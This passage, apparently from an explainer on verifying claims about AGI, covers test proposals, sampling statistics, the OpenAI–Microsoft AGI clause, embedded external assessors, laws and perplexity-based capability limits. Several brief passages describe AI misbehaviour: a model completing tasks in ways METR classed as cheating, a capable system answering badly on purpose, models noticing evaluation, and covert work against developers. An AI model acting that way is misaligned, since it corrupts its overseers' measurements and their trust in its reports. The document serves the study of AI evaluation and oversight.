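Terminology is also in dispute. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the Nature article, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI. A model might be generally intelligent in their sense, because it reasons well about many subjects, but still be unable to learn a job over six months as a new employee would. If that describes the models of February 2026, Chen and colleagues could be right about them even though they don't meet the working definition.

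### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, designed a test that deals with several of these objections. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he proposes giving the test subject, either an AI system or a skilled person, a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For instance, the judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

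The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so a developer can't tune its model to the test. Ng thinks developers do this with ordinary benchmarks, at least indirectly, because the questions are fixed beforehand. He also wants to avoid rewarding deception, as Turing's original game does. In the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on that game, programs did better by imitating human typing errors.

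Of the proposals, this one is closest to the working definition. It tests actual work, includes a period of learning and uses skilled people as the comparison. Its main limitation is that each trial covers one job for a few days. A system that learned to answer calls in that time might still be very bad at managing a warehouse's accounts, or might begin to make serious mistakes in its third week. The test would need to cover many jobs, and the result would depend on who chose them.

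### Why no list of tasks settles the question for every mix

A mathematical argument makes this dependence precise. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI relative to a mix of tasks, meaning a rule for how often each kind of task comes up. One of his conditions is breadth. A system has enough breadth if, for a task drawn at random from the mix,

probability that the system reaches the pass mark ≥ 1 − δ

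where δ is the share of failures that the definition allows. If δ is 5%, the system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks.

A system that can do every office task except negotiate contracts would meet the breadth condition if negotiation made up 1% of the tasks, but not if it made up 10%. The system is the same in both cases, so the answer to whether it is an AGI has to include the mix of tasks.

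Majumdar then considers an evaluator who doesn't know the mix. The evaluator sees some number of tasks drawn from it, with a complete record of what the system did, and must decide whether the system is an AGI for that mix. His theorem is that for any number of tasks and any method of deciding, there is one mix for which the system is an AGI and another for which it isn't, where the method's chances of being right about each add up to no more than 100%. For at least one of the two mixes, then, the evaluator has at most a 50% chance of being right.

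The printed proof doesn't establish this. It compares a mix containing no tasks the system fails with a mix in which the system fails more than a fraction δ of the tasks. An evaluator who samples enough tasks can tell the two apart. If the system fails 6% of the tasks in the second mix, the chance of seeing none of them in 100 random draws is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%.

The conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form if the two mixes are just either side of the pass mark. If the system fails 4.9% of tasks in one mix and 5.1% in the other, the evaluator would need about 130,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of being right in each case. If it fails 4.99% and 5.01%, the evaluator would need about 13 million. However many tasks the evaluator has, some pair of mixes is too close to tell apart, so no finite record guarantees a verdict noticeably better than a coin toss for every possible mix.

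The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to an evaluator who wants one method that works for every mix of tasks. A system that can do some tasks and not others will be close to the pass mark for some mix, since its failure rate can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on what people ask it to do. Employers don't demand a method that works for every mix when they hire an accountant.

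### What does fixing the mix restore?

If people agree on a mix before the test, the system has one definite failure rate, and ordinary statistics can estimate it. They might, for example, draw occupations at random in proportion to how many people work in them, and then draw a job from each. If the system succeeds at all n jobs, they can be 95% confident that its success rate across the whole mix is at least

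0.05^(1/n)

For 20 jobs this is 86%, so the 20 successes out of 20 in the earlier example would not be enough to show that a system can do nearly all professional work. For 59 jobs it is 95%. If the system fails once, the test needs 93 jobs to reach 95%.

A system whose real success rate is very close to the pass mark would still be hard to classify. A practical remedy is to leave a gap between passing and failing. For example, people could agree to say "yes" above 97%, "no" below 93%, and "not clear" in between.

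These calculations also assume that the developer didn't prepare the system for the particular jobs in the test. Majumdar includes a result about this. On average, the gap between a system's score on the test and its score across the whole mix is at most

√(2I ÷ n)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and I measures how much the system depends on the particular test tasks, in the units of information theory. If the developer never saw the tasks, I is zero and the test score is right on average. If I is 2 and there are 100 tasks, the average gap could be as large as 0.2, so a system that scored 95% might really deserve 75%. This is a good argument for Ng's policy of keeping the jobs secret.

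In a second impossibility result, Majumdar uses a classic theorem in computer science to argue that no program can decide from a system's code whether it is an AGI. This is less of an obstacle to outside tests, because testers run the system instead of reading its code. Also, the theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited time and computing power. A tester with enough resources could try every task on any finite list.

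Choosing the mix of jobs is harder than doing the statistics. In the Artificial Analysis index, for example, a change of tasks erased a five-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. Weighting jobs by the number of people who do them fits the working definition fairly well, but Marcus would presumably want more novel tasks, and OpenAI's charter would suggest weighting by economic value. A developer that chooses the mix after seeing its model's results can produce almost any verdict. A mix fixed years ago avoids this problem, but some of its jobs may no longer exist.

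### Will people agree when AGI arrives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no event before AGI will make everyone agree that it is near. He cited a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In his view, people who hear a fire alarm learn both that there may be a fire and that they won't look foolish if they leave. He expected signs of approaching AGI to be like smoke under a door, which people can always explain away.

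Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, argued in her 2021 reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, that alarms of this kind are unusual and that people often respond to a danger together without one. Evidence accumulates, some people start to talk about it, and worry gradually becomes normal. For instance, many countries have taken expensive measures against climate change, although no single event made everyone realize at once that it was time to act.

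Both of them were discussing whether people would see AGI coming. In September 2026, people disagreed about whether Astra already was AGI, even though they could use it or at least read dozens of its test results. Agreement ought to be easier about an existing system than about a forecast, because people can put the system to work.

Better evidence could settle some of that disagreement. Walsh doubts that Astra matches all human abilities, but he might change his mind if he spent a month looking for simple tasks it couldn't do and found none. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a different objection, telling Information Age that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. No score could answer that objection until people agreed on what they were measuring. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore seems to extend to AGI's arrival as long as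 each side can choose its own definition.

Grace's reply also applies here. Governments and companies don't have to agree that a system is AGI before they respond to what it can do. On the day Huang declared AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, The Next Web reported.

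## How could a claim that AGI exists, or does not, be verified?

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights and payments, so they needed to agree on whether a system was AGI. Other companies could respond to what a system did without agreeing on that.

### The AGI clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a series of announcements about the clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't say how to test for it.

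In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profits. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can check past profits, but this definition reportedly concerned the ability to generate them, so the companies might still have had to argue about a forecast. The profit definition also fits the working definition badly, because an ordinary chatbot could earn $100 billion if enough people subscribed, while an AGI might earn much less if several rivals had one too.

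In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test. The panel would also have acted only after a declaration, so it could not have detected an AGI that OpenAI did not declare.

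OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition and process had not changed, but they replaced the deal two months later. In matching statements on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and that Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

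The April statements mention neither AGI nor the panel, so the panel's abolition is an inference, though a widely shared one, and some press reports were still describing the panel in August. Exame (2026) concluded that OpenAI no longer had a panel or any formal duty to announce AGI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also read the new wording as the end of the AGI condition. The statements don't mention the rights to research methods, which had depended on the panel's verdict, so what happened to those rights is less certain. But Tech Trenches reports that Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". It seems safe to conclude that nobody now has a contractual duty to check whether OpenAI has built AGI.

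### A procedure for checking a claim of AGI

A panel that took its job seriously would have needed something like the following procedure.

1. The developer and the assessors publish the definition, the mix of tasks, the pass mark and the scoring rules before any testing.
2. The developer names one system, including the harness, and stops changing it.
3. Outsiders draw fresh tasks at random from the agreed mix. Some take weeks, and some require the system to learn unfamiliar work.
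4. Competent professionals do a sample of the same tasks, and judges grade all the work without knowing who did it.
5. The assessors record all human help, every failed attempt and the total cost.
6. A second team repeats the test with new tasks.

A case from June 2026 shows why scoring rules have to be set before testing. METR was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol completed some tasks in ways that METR classified as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure, but a company that wanted to claim AGI could still have quoted that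 figure. In professional work the right rule is usually obvious, since an accountant who balances the books by altering the figures has failed, but it's still better to write the rule down before anyone knows which models' scores it will lower.

The assessors also need the right to publish a finding that a system failed. METR (2026) discloses that it evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. That may be tolerable for a routine evaluation, but a claim of AGI could be worth many billions of dollars to the company making it.

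Step 4 includes professionals because nobody knows in advance how often competent people fail a given set of tasks. If they fail 10%, a pass mark of 95% would be stricter than the working definition. Blind grading matters because judges who know that a machine wrote a report may be harsher or more easily impressed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to safety, in which the developer states its safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. A claim of AGI could be tested this way if the developer had to state it precisely enough for a failure to disprove it.

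### How many tasks are enough?

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than about 5% of the tasks in the agreed mix, assessors need it to complete about 60 randomly drawn tasks without a failure. A system that fails only 2% of tasks would usually fail at least one of the 60 and be rejected. A longer test that allows a few failures is much fairer to good systems like this one, and slightly stricter on systems that should not pass.

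| The system's real failure rate | Chance of passing: 60 tasks, no failures | Chance of passing: 300 tasks, up to 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 30% | 85% |
| 1% | 55% | over 99% |

An average over the whole mix can also hide the fact that a system cannot do one job at all. If legal work made up 3% of the tasks, a system that failed all of it and nothing else would still have a 16% chance (0.97^60) of passing all 60 tasks in a test. Assessors who wanted to draw a conclusion about each of 20 large occupations would need about 60 tasks from each, or 1,200 in total.

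Repeated attempts are a bigger danger than a small sample. A system that fails 5% of tasks would have about a 61% chance of passing the 60-task test at least once in 20 attempts. Assessors therefore have to count every attempt, including those by slightly different versions of the model.

The test would not be especially expensive by the industry's standards. If each of 300 tasks took a professional a week and cost $3,000 in wages, the human work would cost $900,000. Paying judges and assessors might double or triple that. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on its Navier–Stokes proof. Getting the developer to agree to the test is harder than paying for it.

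### What can a developer prove without giving access?

Even if a developer refuses to let anyone in, outsiders could send it 300 short tasks from dozens of occupations and ask for the answers within an hour. If the work was good, people probably couldn't have done most of it, because the developer would have needed hundreds of professionals in the right fields on standby. To stop either side from choosing convenient tasks, the developer could name the system to be tested on Monday, and Tuesday's lottery numbers could determine which tasks are used from a large pool.

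A time limit short enough to stop people from secretly helping the system also rules out testing most of what matters about AGI. A system can't show in an hour that it can learn a job or work for a month without steering. With a longer deadline, staff could quietly fix its mistakes. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether one system had done all the tasks or the developer had passed them to a dozen specialist models.

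A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets a developer prove later that it had a result by a certain date, without revealing the result at the time. A standard algorithm called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Anyone with the file can calculate the string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that produces the same string. A company with a secret proof could publish the 64 characters today and the proof in two years, and anyone could then confirm that the two matched. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later.

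The fingerprint doesn't show who or what wrote the file. A developer can also mislead people by publishing many fingerprints. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A developer could fingerprint all of them, wait, and reveal only the set that turned out to be right. A mathematical proof doesn't have this problem, because a wrong proof is still wrong when the developer reveals it. For anything else, outsiders would want one fingerprint covering a list of every attempt, including the failures.

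A developer could also fingerprint its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) together with a log of the model's work. If the developer later claimed to have had AGI since March, it could not rewrite the log to support that claim. But it might have invented or edited the log before fingerprinting it, and only an insider could have noticed.

Remote evidence also can't show that a developer lacks an ability. A developer can show that its system has an ability by using it, but bad answers don't show that the ability is missing, because a capable system can answer badly on purpose.

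### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The alternative is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Until recently, they usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such tests would miss an AGI that its developer never meant to release. In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI's systems.

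On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. The table draws on their announcements and on the long extracts from OpenAI's post in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
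| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

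All four are studying alignment, safeguards or monitoring, so none of them will determine whether OpenAI has AGI. The arrangement is still relevant, because anyone assessing that would need much the same access to unreleased models, logs and staff.

That access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request to see more, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

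If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

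Messages and conversations would be especially useful for checking a claim of AGI, because that is where people mention having to rescue the model halfway through a job. Logs selected by the developer might not include this.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

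A more serious restriction in Transluce's agreement is that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Transluce noticed that an internal model could do nearly any office job, it could tell the committee but not the public. The absence of a public report from Transluce is therefore almost equally likely whether or not such a model exists, which means its likelihood ratio is very close to one.

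A few people may also be unable to check so much material. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Auditors of a month's unsteered work would face the same difficulty, because they would have to search the records for human help.

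*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends much stronger terms. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and for evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own staff who assess similar risks. Its minimum list of subjects covers alignment, security controls and the monitoring of internal agents. A test of general professional ability would be easy to add, since most of the work in an embedded assessment is arranging the access.

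Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say clearly that it breaks Altman's promise. That seems fair. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

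### What does the law require?

Existing laws do little to help outsiders verify such a claim, because they regulate risk, training compute and release rather than AGI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering an unreleased model. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The public has no right to see these summaries. A developer could also comply without mentioning AGI, since a system that was good at accountancy and law might not create the kind of risk the statute describes. SB 53 also requires a public report on each model, but only when the developer releases the model.

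The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP in training, or after they learn that it will. In principle, the Commission could hear about a model before its release. But every frontier model passes that threshold, so a notification would hardly distinguish an AGI from the rest. The Act also mostly covers models that companies place on the European market and exempts research and testing before then, so it would probably not cover a model that its developer used only for its own research.

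SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than either reporting duty. But it might not protect an employee who revealed the existence of an AGI that posed no such danger.

### Why is "no one has AGI" harder to verify?

If assessors have full access to a single system, they can usually show that it is not AGI more easily than they can show that it is. If the system can't learn an unfamiliar job after weeks of trying, they can stop testing and conclude that it is not AGI.

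When a model fails a test, assessors have to be sure that a poor harness didn't cause the failure and that the model wasn't holding back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated and current methods for auditing alignment to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assessors would therefore want to see the model's work for its developer as well as its test results.

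The claim that no one has AGI covers every developer that could have built it, including any that train models at undeclared sites. The best precedent for checking such a claim is a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was studying the risks from agents that developers use internally rather than looking for AGI, but the pilot shows that competing companies will sometimes let the same outsiders examine their best models in the same month.

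The pilot also shows how much would remain unexamined, since it included neither SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2, nor any Chinese developer. To see how much such gaps matter, suppose that ten developers are able to build an AGI and that there is a 10% chance that exactly one of them has done so, with each equally likely to be the one. Suppose also that auditors find an AGI 90% of the time if it is there and never raise a false alarm.

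| Developers audited | Probability that someone has AGI if no audit finds it |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% |

With eight developers audited, most of the remaining 3% probability that AGI exists comes from the two unaudited developers, so better audits of the other eight would barely lower it. The real figure would probably be higher, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to refuse an audit. If each of the two refusers were five times as likely to have AGI as each of the others, the probability after eight clean audits would be about 6%, roughly the same as if auditors had examined only five developers chosen at random.

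A negative result also goes out of date. METR's pilot covered the four weeks to 16 March, so a company could have finished a model the next day without contradicting it. Maintaining a claim that no one has AGI would require auditing every developer on the list every few months and keeping the list current.

### What would a limit on capability require?

OpenAI has proposed rules that depend on this kind of verification. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

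The measure they favour is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best guide to progress in AI is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model gives a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that might come next. The log-perplexity is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

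over a large sample, so a lower number means better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of test data, which comes from the company's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model reached about 0.76 and began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

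Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to monitor what models do. He expects more major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%. He says OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Perplexity has advantages for an inspector over a test of professional work. A computer can calculate it without judges or professionals, so the same assessors could measure it at ten developers every month. One researcher at METR prefers perplexity over computing power as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

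Perplexity would be a poor test of AGI on its own. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't translate directly into performance on tasks, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without changing its score. Two companies' models could therefore have the same perplexity even if only one had the harness and later training needed to do a professional's job. Companies also use different data. Microsoft's head of AI objects that their scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

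The comparison problem looks solvable. A neutral body could write or collect new text, keep it secret, and have assessors run it through every developer's best model on the developer's own premises. It would have to score the models per character rather than per token, because developers divide text into tokens differently.

Coverage is the harder problem, as it is for AGI. Confirming that no developer has a model beyond a limit would mean identifying all the capable developers, examining their unreleased models and making sure that none had submitted a weaker model in place of its best. OpenAI says shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but a rule that others could secretly break would still leave them behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the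 first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
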